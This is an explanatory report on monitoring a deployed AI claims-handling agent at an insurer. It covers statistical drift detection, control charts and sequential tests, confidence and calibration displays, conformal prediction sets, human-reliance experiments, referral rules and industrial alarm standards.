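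*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of such tests on images altered by noise, rotation and other changes. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities on old and new images. It detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it detected 25% from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. Flood claims are 4% of the insurer's total, so a test on all claims could miss a change in them, and the insurer should test them separately.

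Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected a difference that did not hurt the classifier's accuracy. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

Their suggestion for telling harmful changes from harmless ones is still useful. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new examples from old, then obtained correct labels for the examples it rated most likely to be new. At the insurer, such a classifier would soon pick out claims made on the new flood form. A handler who checked 40 of those claims would find about 12 wrong decisions, even if nobody had considered flood claims a risk.

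### False alerts from testing many features

An insurer might track 40 features of its claims, such as amount, postcode, customer age and length of description. If it tests each one for drift every day at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone will produce an average of two alerts a day. If the features are independent, about 87% of days will have at least one false alert (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87).

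The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 40 features, each test uses a threshold of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. That keeps false alerts to at most 5% of days, which is still about 18 days a year. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. But Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that many separate tests with this correction performed about as well as a single test of all features together.

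A monitor may correctly detect a change that is harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two AI models that read chest X-rays. The researchers altered the numbers inside each model in ways that did not affect its answers. A monitor that tracked those numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the X-rays themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%.

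Changes in the outputs better predicted one measure of harm, the error in the models' stated probabilities. The internal monitor was best at predicting harm to the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The alterations were artificial and both models missed the preset quality standard, but two other models that met a lower standard gave the same result for the harmless changes. Badea and colleagues conclude that monitoring systems should report what an alarm measures. The insurer's alert should therefore read "Flood claims look different from January's", and should read "Flood decisions are getting worse" only when somebody has checked decisions.

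### How many decisions to check

Suppose handlers check 100 claims a day, chosen at random from all 10,000. The expected number of errors is three on an ordinary day and about four after the form changes. A control chart, which factories have used for decades, plots such figures with a limit that chance alone will rarely exceed. With a normal error rate *p* and *n* checked claims, the usual three-sigma limit is:

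*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The limit for a single day is 8.1 errors, so a day with four attracts no attention. Averaging over more days lowers the limit, which is 3% + 5.1%/√*d* after *d* days. The true error rate is now 4.08%, and the limit takes about 23 days to fall to that level. Even then, the average has only about a 50% chance of being over the limit. By that time, the agent has made nearly 2,500 extra wrong decisions on flood claims.

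This assumes that the average starts on the day the form changes, but nobody would know to start it then. If the average already includes 100 good days, it takes about 60 days to reach even odds.

Checking 50 flood claims a day takes half the work and is far more effective. The expected number of errors rises from 1.5 to 15, which is above the limit of 5.1. Six or more errors would occur by chance on about one day in 270, but are almost certain on the first day of the new form. Checking the handler's usual 40 claims would be nearly as effective.

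If the insurer has only the random sample, a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better than a running average. Each day, software adds the number of errors above an allowance to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it would turn negative:

C_today = max(0, C_yesterday + errors today − normal errors − *k*)

The display raises an alarm when C passes a limit, *h*. Setting *k* to half the increase that the insurer wants to detect gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides. The insurer wants to detect an increase of 1.08 errors, so *k* is 0.54. Three days with 5, 4 and 6 errors would take C from 0 to 1.46, then 1.92, then 4.38.

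A common choice for *h* is five times the day-to-day standard deviation, or about 8.5 errors here. After the form changes, C rises by an average of 0.54 a day and reaches 8.5 in roughly 16 days. Earlier good days do not delay this much, since C never falls below zero. This setting produces a false alarm perhaps twice a year. When the chart is set to detect a larger increase of one standard deviation, the same *h* gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

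A CUSUM can reveal drift a week sooner, whereas checking the right group of claims reveals it three weeks sooner. The insurer should therefore decide which claims to sample before putting much effort into choosing a chart.

### Tests that respond only when errors rise

Looking at a chart every day creates the same problem as testing many features, since each look is another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however often the supervisor looks.

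A simple sequential test for flood claims starts with a score of 1. After each check, software multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 30% error rate divided by its probability at a 3% error rate. A wrong decision multiplies the score by 0.30/0.03 = 10, and a right one by 0.70/0.97 ≈ 0.72. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 100. If the error rate stays at 3% or below, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If accuracy falls to 70% on the day the test begins, the alarm sounds after about a dozen checks. An improvement in accuracy cannot set it off, because right decisions lower the score.

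A good record makes this test much slower to raise an alarm. After ten ordinary days of 50 checks each, the score is so close to zero that it needs between five and six bad days to reach 100. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this problem and turns the test into a form of CUSUM, but the insurer loses the lifetime limit on false alarms.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a sequential test that needs fewer human checks. A second AI model judges the decisions that nobody has checked, and a small number of human checks corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

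error rate = judge's rate on unchecked claims + (handler's rate − judge's rate on checked claims)

Suppose the judge marks 22% of the 360 unchecked flood decisions as wrong. Of the 40 checked decisions, it marks nine (22.5%) as wrong and the handler marks 12 (30%). The judge is missing errors, so we add the 7.5-point difference to its 22%, which gives an estimated error rate of 29.5%. The full method also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts have predicted the human ones poorly.

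The test then averages these estimates over the whole period since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when even a cautiously low figure for that average (L) exceeds a cautiously high figure for the original error rate (U) by more than a tolerated amount (ε):

L > U + ε

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small language model that answered questions, with one checked and 15 unchecked answers at each step. At step 200 they switched to harder questions, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 when the test used only the checked answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about 450.

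These gains are modest, and the delay is long partly because the average includes all the good steps from before the switch. Such an average suits a supervisor who wants to know about lasting decline and is willing to wait. The insurer would do better with an ordinary control chart, which could detect its flood problem in a day.

### Estimating harm without any right answers

Some methods require no human checks. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), one detector from 2024 trains a model to estimate the main system's errors, then monitors those estimates for a rise. Another, from 2025, adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones.

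The results so far are mixed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found significant shifts in data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals without using the patients' outcomes. Retraining the model when the monitor detected drift improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But when Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, the method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which does not use the right answers, never raised an alarm during the experiment. Badea and colleagues built a model to estimate errors, but it explained less than a tenth of the variation in them, so they did not consider its poor results a fair test of the approach.

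A model that estimates the agent's errors would have been trained on the old flood forms, so it might misread the new form in the same way as the agent and fail to detect the errors. The insurer could use such estimates to choose extra claims for the handler to review, but shouldn't use them to cancel the handler's daily sample.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* points out that none of these detectors connects its output to a procedure for responding. At the insurer, the alert could come with an instruction to check 40 of the unusual claims before the end of the day.

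### Right answers that arrive late

If nobody checks a sample, the insurer learns about mistakes only from complaints. Suppose customers eventually complain about half of all wrong decisions, but only a tenth of those complaints arrive within a week. The chart shows the share of each day's decisions that have drawn no complaint so far.

| Day of decision | Wrong decisions | Complaints so far | Accuracy on the chart |
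|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, several months ago | 300 | 150 | 98.5% |
| Day of the new form, one week ago | 408 | 20 | 99.8% |

The newest days on this chart will always look healthy, and the worst day has the best figure. Comparing days at the same age corrects this. After one week, an ordinary day has about 15 complaints and the day of the new form has about 20, which is suggestive but could be chance. For flood claims alone, an ordinary day has fewer than one complaint and the day of the new form has six, which is worth investigating. Days too recent to compare should appear in grey, without a figure.

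Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring an earlier outcome. A hospital whose model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days can check how well it predicts survival for five days. Hospitals can also monitor the AI's own answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts to detect when AI tools began to report a finding on chest X-rays more or less often than expected, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The insurer could chart the share of flood claims that the agent refuses, because it knows that share immediately. An increase from 10% to 35% would be a good reason to check some refusals, though a storm that damaged many uninsured basements could cause the same increase.

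The FAMOS investigators also lost some of their evidence. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, and they extracted one site's data after that, so they could not reanalyse it. The insurer should keep each claim's details at least until the claim's outcome is known.

Sometimes the insurer never learns the right answer. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim as fraudulent and the customer gives up, the insurer's records will show a fraud prevented. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, staff treat the patient, and if the pressure then stays up, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. A useful model can therefore appear to be getting worse. Feng and colleagues say the best statistical solution is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients, but the ethics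 of doing so need scrutiny. The insurer can more easily use the handler's independent checks, because they don't delay anyone's payment.

### Baselines that move

Many charts compare today's figure with a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 30 days. This avoids false alerts when business changes with the seasons, but the baseline absorbs a slow decline. Suppose the error rate on flood claims starts at 3% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every day. Leaving chance aside, this is what two charts would show:

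| Day | Error rate | Above the previous 30 days' average | Above a fixed line at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 1.55 points | 5 points |
| 150 | 18% | 1.55 points | 15 points |
| 270 | 30% | 1.55 points | 27 points |

An alarm set five points above the reference would sound on day 50 with the fixed line, but never with the rolling one. A rolling comparison also eventually hides a sudden fault. A month after the new form arrives, the baseline is 30%, so the difference is zero and the alarm has cleared, although nobody has fixed the fault.

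A system's performance can stay fairly stable for years. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in an algorithm used by the US Veterans Health Administration. But supervisors get no evidence of such stability from a chart that cannot show a slow decline.

The display should therefore always include a fixed reference line, based on a period when people had checked many decisions. To account for seasonal differences, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value and charting the departure from it. Sometimes the reference has to change, for instance when new policy terms make claims harder to judge. A named person should then approve the new line, and the chart should keep the old one with the date of the change and the reason for it. Otherwise, a team could make a bad month look normal by updating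 the reference.

### What to draw on the chart

The insurer's drift chart could combine five elements, each of which protects against a different misreading.

| Element | What the supervisor sees | Likely misreading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference line | 3% wrong, from January's checks | A slow decline looks normal |
| Interval | The true error rate is probably between 19% and 44% | A chance rise looks like a trend, or a real one looks like chance |
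| Sample size | 15 wrong of 50 checked | A figure from three checks looks as solid as one from 300 |
| Date of the last verified outcome | Latest decision checked: 3 June | A week without checks looks like a week without errors |
| Change marks | 20 May: model version changed. 3 June: new flood form | Nobody connects the decline with its likely cause |

The interval is also useful on good days. If the handler finds no errors in 50 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. The interval surrounds the day's figure and shows how high the true rate might be, whereas control limits surround the reference line and help the supervisor judge whether a day is unusual. Drawing both for every day would clutter the chart, so a sensible compromise is to draw the limits throughout and show the interval only for the day the supervisor selects.

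Software should automatically mark when something changed, using the model's version number, the results on the fixed test claims and the form's version, because busy people forget to do it. A person has to enter changes to policy terms. A mark next to a rise in errors shows only a possible cause, since two changes may fall in the same week and either, or neither, may have caused the rise.

There is little evidence about how people use such charts. Zhang, Rabanser, Badea and their colleagues measured how well statistics detect change, not whether a supervisor would notice it on a screen. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* is an interview study, so it can show what radiologists do and find difficult, but not which chart helps them find a fault soonest. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,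 Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage, and they list how often to monitor among the open questions. The case for the fixed line and the sample size rests on arithmetic, so it is fairly secure. The insurer would have to test on its own staff whether supervisors read an interval correctly or would do better with the plain words "15 wrong of 50".

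## Showing how uncertain the AI is

A drift chart describes many decisions together. A handler who opens a single claim wants to know how far to trust the agent's decision on that claim. A display can offer three kinds of evidence, and they can disagree. For a flood claim on the new form, it might show:

| What the display shows | Example | Where it comes from | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
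| Confidence in this output | "95% sure: pay £4,200" | The agent | The agent has misread the form without any sign of trouble |
| Past accuracy on similar cases | "28 of the last 40 flood claims right" | The handler's checks | The checks are few, or this claim differs from the checked ones |
| Unfamiliarity | "This version of the form was not in the test claims" | A comparison with the claims used to build and test the agent | The form is new but the agent reads it well |

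A bare "Confidence: 95%" leaves people to guess what the number means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The label should therefore specify what the figure measures.

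### Where a confidence figure comes from

Software can calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next tokens. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in two ways in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). For multiple-choice questions, they read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and scaled them to add up to 100%. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true".

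Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is correct. A correct word can get a low probability because a synonym would also have fitted. An agent that copies an account number from the wrong line of a form can give every digit a probability near 100%. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied an AI agent that picked puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. The token probabilities behind its choices implied 97% confidence on average, but it was right 53% of the time.

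Repeated sampling works even when a provider withholds token probabilities. Software gives the agent the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and reports the share in the largest group. If the agent refuses a claim in six runs out of ten, the software reports 60% confidence in refusing. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it detects only mistakes that vary between runs. If the new form leads the agent to the wrong line every time, all ten runs will produce the same wrong answer and the software will report 100% confidence.

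Agreement between different models can mislead as well. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether coding agents would succeed at 100 programming tasks. Before the agents started work, the models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When estimating the age at which a person would die, they stated a 34% chance of being within a year of the correct age, but were that close only about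 10% of the time. Stated confidence is therefore likely to mislead an insurer most on the claims its agent handles worst.

Coding agents' estimates were further off. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent, built on the same model, review each finished task and estimate the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the tasks had succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor should see evidence of that before relying on their estimates.

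It is unclear whether token probabilities or stated confidence generally works better. Poelitz and colleagues got better calibration by asking the model separately how likely each puzzle piece was, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found asking the model less accurate than reading its token probabilities. The insurer can find out which works better for its own agent by comparing both measures with the handler's checks.

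### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure. Suppose the insurer wants the set to contain the right outcome at least 95% of the time, and its agent gives a probability to "pay in full", "pay in part" and "refuse":

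1. Take 500 old claims with known outcomes. Score each claim as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right outcome.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 476th as the cutoff, because 501 × 0.95 rounds up to 476.
3. For a new claim, score each possible outcome in the same way and keep those below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.80, the set includes every outcome with a probability above 20%. A claim with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% gets the set "pay in full or pay in part". A clear-cut claim gets a single outcome, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the agent is.

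The method works with any model, but the 95% is an average over all claims. If the sets contained the right outcome for 99% of other claims and for none of the flood claims, the overall rate would still be 95%. The method also assumes that new claims resemble the 500 old ones, and a new form breaks that assumption.

### Calibration error and what it hides

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. An analyst sorts the decisions into bands by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

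calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of decisions in band b and *N* is the total. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the error is zero.

Suppose the insurer's agent states 95% confidence on its 400 flood claims but gets only 70% of them right, while its confidence on the other 9,600 claims is perfectly calibrated. Only the flood claims add to the overall calibration error, and they add (400 / 10,000) × 25 points, or 1 percentage point. A dashboard would show an excellent calibration error of 1%, even though the agent was 95% confident in 120 wrong decisions that day.

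The error can fall to zero. If the same band also contains 2,000 theft claims, and the agent states 95% confidence on each and is always right, it gets 100 more of them right than predicted. Those cancel the 100 extra failures on flood claims.

The insurer should therefore calculate the error for each type of claim. Small samples exaggerate it, because chance differences in either direction count as error. On 40 checked claims, a perfectly calibrated agent that stated 95% would still show an error of two or three points on average, far less than the 25-point gap on flood claims.

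A well-calibrated agent can still give a supervisor no help in finding its mistakes. An agent that states 97% confidence in every claim and is right on 97% of them has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 3% are wrong. Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

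In Kaddour and colleagues' results, a standard statistical correction cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 42 points to 1. The AUC stayed at 0.58 because the correction lowers the estimates without changing their order. A display that used the corrected figures would show accurate percentages but still be of little use for deciding which tasks to check.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating also helped. Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error fell from 37 points to 24 and its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks the rise in AUC could be chance.

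### Early evidence from driving simulators

Some of the most encouraging results come from studies of automated driving. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller et al., 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which the automation drove while people did other tasks. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers had more time left before a collision than the others, and they trusted the automation more. Also in 2013, Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who could see the car's uncertainty took over faster when needed but trusted the system less.

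Kunze (2019), in *Automation transparency*, also found safer takeovers, but the visual display significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks.

A driver who sees the symbol can look at the road and judge the danger directly. Later experiments with language models have been less encouraging, perhaps because someone reading a chatbot's answer to a medical question usually has no similar way to check it.

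### What people think language models know

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation but no confidence figure, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59, compared with 0.75 or more for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that did not reach the reader.

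People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that a redesigned agent trace raised confidence but not accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates followed the wording. When the team kept only the cases in which the wording matched the token probabilities, both calibration and AUC improved, but the participants' own answers to the questions did not. People who suspected an answer was wrong rarely knew the right one, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the gap may differ for today's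 systems.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or the doubtful words highlighted in red.

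| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Highlighting significantly increased agreement with the AI, and agreement was higher on both its right and wrong answers. People who saw a score for each step opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Perhaps the scores made people feel that somebody had already checked the answers.

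Confidence displays can also have very small effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Some groups saw confidence as a percentage, with 85% for high and 30% for low. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. But each participant judged only one screenshot and had nothing at stake, so people who use a display every day may respond more strongly.

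The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues is closer to supervising an agent. They asked 210 people to judge recorded moves by the agent that placed puzzle pieces, usually without seeing its board. When people had only the agent's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message, and a sentence of doubt to the messages for moves they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

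No real agent can identify which of its moves are wrong. When the sentences of doubt were based on the agent's own uncertainty instead, which was barely better than chance at predicting errors (AUC of about 0.55), people deferred to them without making better decisions. Precise descriptions of what the agent did are easier to copy. At the insurer, replacing "paid the claim" with "paid £4,200 to the account on line 6 of the form" would give a handler an amount and an account to check.

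Other studies disagree about whether confidence displays help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's performance. In breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that showing low confidence made people slower and less likely to agree with the AI, while showing high confidence slightly reduced their performance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explaining the uncertainty may not help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's confidence nor their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI.

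There is less evidence about showing past accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37% of answers right by themselves and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, which means many of them rejected advice that was better than their own judgement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing whether measured reliability helps people judge how far to trust an agent better than the agent's statements about itself do. Until somebody runs that test, the main argument for showing past accuracy is that it is based on decisions that have been checked.

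### Choosing a format

The best format depends on what the person can do with the information.

| Format | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People see many cases and soon learn which were right | It looks more exact than it is |
| Phrase, such as "I'm not sure" | People read one message at a time | Readers interpret the same phrase differently |
| Colour | Someone has to scan a long list | It hides small differences and can make weak evidence look settled |
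| Highlighted passage | The reader can compare the passage with a source document | Everything else looks verified |
| Range or set of answers | The output is an amount or a forecast, or several answers are plausible | Wide ranges and long lists give little guidance |
| Abstention and referral | A person can do better on the case and has time for it | Too many referrals, or none for confident mistakes |

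Small changes in wording can matter. In an earlier experiment cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. A designer who uses phrases to express uncertainty should choose a few, tie each to a measured level of accuracy, and keep the agent from using any others.

Highlighting suits the insurer's scanned forms better than it suited medical questions, because the handler can check a highlighted account number against the scan in a few seconds. A reader with no medical training can't check a highlighted drug name that way.

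For a payment, a range such as "£3,800 to £6,100" conveys more than "82% sure", but people may not like it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly change that. Confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so lower confidence was not necessarily a bad result.

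Conformal sets have helped people in some experiments. Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming the object in a briefly flashed photograph, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the three-answer lists (59% versus 55% on the emotion task), although the sets and lists contained the right answer about equally often. But the AI's top answer alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where it was right 67% of the time.

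In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that prediction sets did as well as or worse than showing only the top answer on easy images. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), researchers also lack a clear account of how a person should combine a set with their own knowledge. At the insurer, a set would suit a handler who has to decide a difficult claim anyway and wants to know which outcomes are plausible.

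### Referring a case to a person

None of these formats works for a supervisor monitoring 21 claims a minute. At that speed, uncertainty is mainly useful for deciding when the agent should abstain, which means leaving a claim undecided and referring it to a person.

The designer has to choose which claims the agent refers to a human handler. A rule that refers every claim below 90% confidence would miss all the flood claims in the calibration example, because the agent reports 95% confidence on them. A rule that refers every claim on an unfamiliar form would catch them all, but it would send handlers 400 claims a day. At ten minutes each, more than eight handlers would need a full day to review them. If the agent gets 30% of these claims wrong, the handlers spend about 33 minutes for each mistake they prevent. If it is as accurate on the new form as on the old one, they spend about five and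 a half hours per mistake.

A rule that needs less staff time is to refer the first 50 claims on any unfamiliar form, which takes one handler about a day, and hold the rest until the results are in. If the agent would have got two wrong, it can resume processing claims. If it would have got 15 wrong, the insurer has avoided most of the damage by delaying flood customers' claims by a day.

Referral also assumes that the person will do better than the agent. Cresswell and colleagues found that people working without the AI's help did worst on the examples that produced large conformal sets, so cases that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. The insurer should have a second handler decide some of the referred claims independently, to learn how often the first handler is right.

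Designers can't leave the model to decide when to refer an instruction back to a person. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and both acted on most of the instructions they were least certain about. Software outside the model should enforce the referral rule.

The display also has to show when the AI abstains. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) describes an assistant that highlights likely targets in a virtual scene but shows nothing until its estimates settle, because its designers considered misleading cues worse than none. A lack of highlights could then mean either that the assistant is uncertain or that it has found no targets, much as silence from Air France 447's stall warning was ambiguous. A referred claim should therefore appear as "Not decided: unfamiliar form", with a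 count of those waiting.

### Whether a wrong confidence display is worse than none

Some designers prefer to leave confidence off the screen because a wrong figure gives false reassurance. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the harm caused by wrong confidence figures. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

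Accuracy rose by 11.9 points with calibrated confidence figures, 7.2 points with overconfident ones and 6.5 with underconfident ones. Only about a quarter of the people shown wrong figures noticed the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people that the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters now noticed, but they trusted the AI less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall.

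Everybody in these experiments saw a confidence figure, so the results show that wrong figures are worse than right ones, but not that they are worse than none. The puzzle experiment supports the objection more directly, since poorly targeted expressions of doubt could do more harm than good there. But people still form an impression when the figure is left out. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments saw no figure and overestimated the models anyway.

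People can learn to correct for a confidence figure that is wrong in a consistent way. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people predict from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right, with immediate feedback on each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. The insurer's handlers are in a harder position than most of these participants, because feedback can take weeks and the agent's confidence is wrong only on flood claims.

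The objection holds for any confidence figure that hasn't passed a check against the insurer's own claims. The insurer can do this check by comparing the agent's confidence with the handler's results for each claim type. On flood claims, the agent's 95% confidence implies about two wrong decisions in 40, but the handler found 12. The display should replace that confidence figure with "28 of the last 40 right". If the agent's confidence is off by a similar amount on every claim type, a statistical correction can fix it. If its confidence is no higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, the display should leave the figure out, even when average confidence matches the share of decisions that were right.

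The handler who does the daily check decides without seeing the agent's answer, and should not see its confidence either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. The insurer also should not save time by checking only low-confidence claims, because the handler would then never open the flood claims with 95% confidence, and nobody would discover that the figure was wrong.

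## Setting alarms that people can answer

The insurer's agent settles 21 claims a minute, too many for anyone to read a confidence figure on each, so the display has to interrupt supervisors when they need to step in. Every interruption takes attention, whether or not it is justified. A designer who adds alarms one at a time, each for a good reason, can end up with so many that supervisors ignore them all.

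### Every alarm needs a response

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have three main documents on alarms. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, has an international counterpart, IEC 62682. Both build on EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants.

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the requirement that an alarm must need a timely response. Designers can test each proposed alarm against this requirement by writing down what the supervisor should do, how soon, and what will happen otherwise. If the supervisor has nothing to do, the message should be presented as something other than an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, treats alerts, events and prompts as separate from alarms.

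| Message at the insurer | What the supervisor should do | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of the last 40 flood decisions were wrong | Hold flood payments now | Alarm |
| No log records for two minutes | Hold flood claims and large payments | Alarm |
| The agent could not read a scanned form | Nothing; a handler types it in today | Handlers' work queue |
| The agent finished a batch of 500 claims | Nothing | Log |

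### Target rates and measured rates

Answering an alarm takes longer than silencing it. According to Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, the operator has to detect the alarm, investigate, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked. One alarm every ten minutes generally leaves time for the operator's other duties, and two every ten minutes is the most a person can manage for long.

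These counts are rough, because some alarms take far more work than others. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare. If the level is too high in a tank with three inlets and three outlets, any of the six could be responsible, alone or in combination. Hollifield thinks an operator might manage only a few alarms of that kind in an hour.

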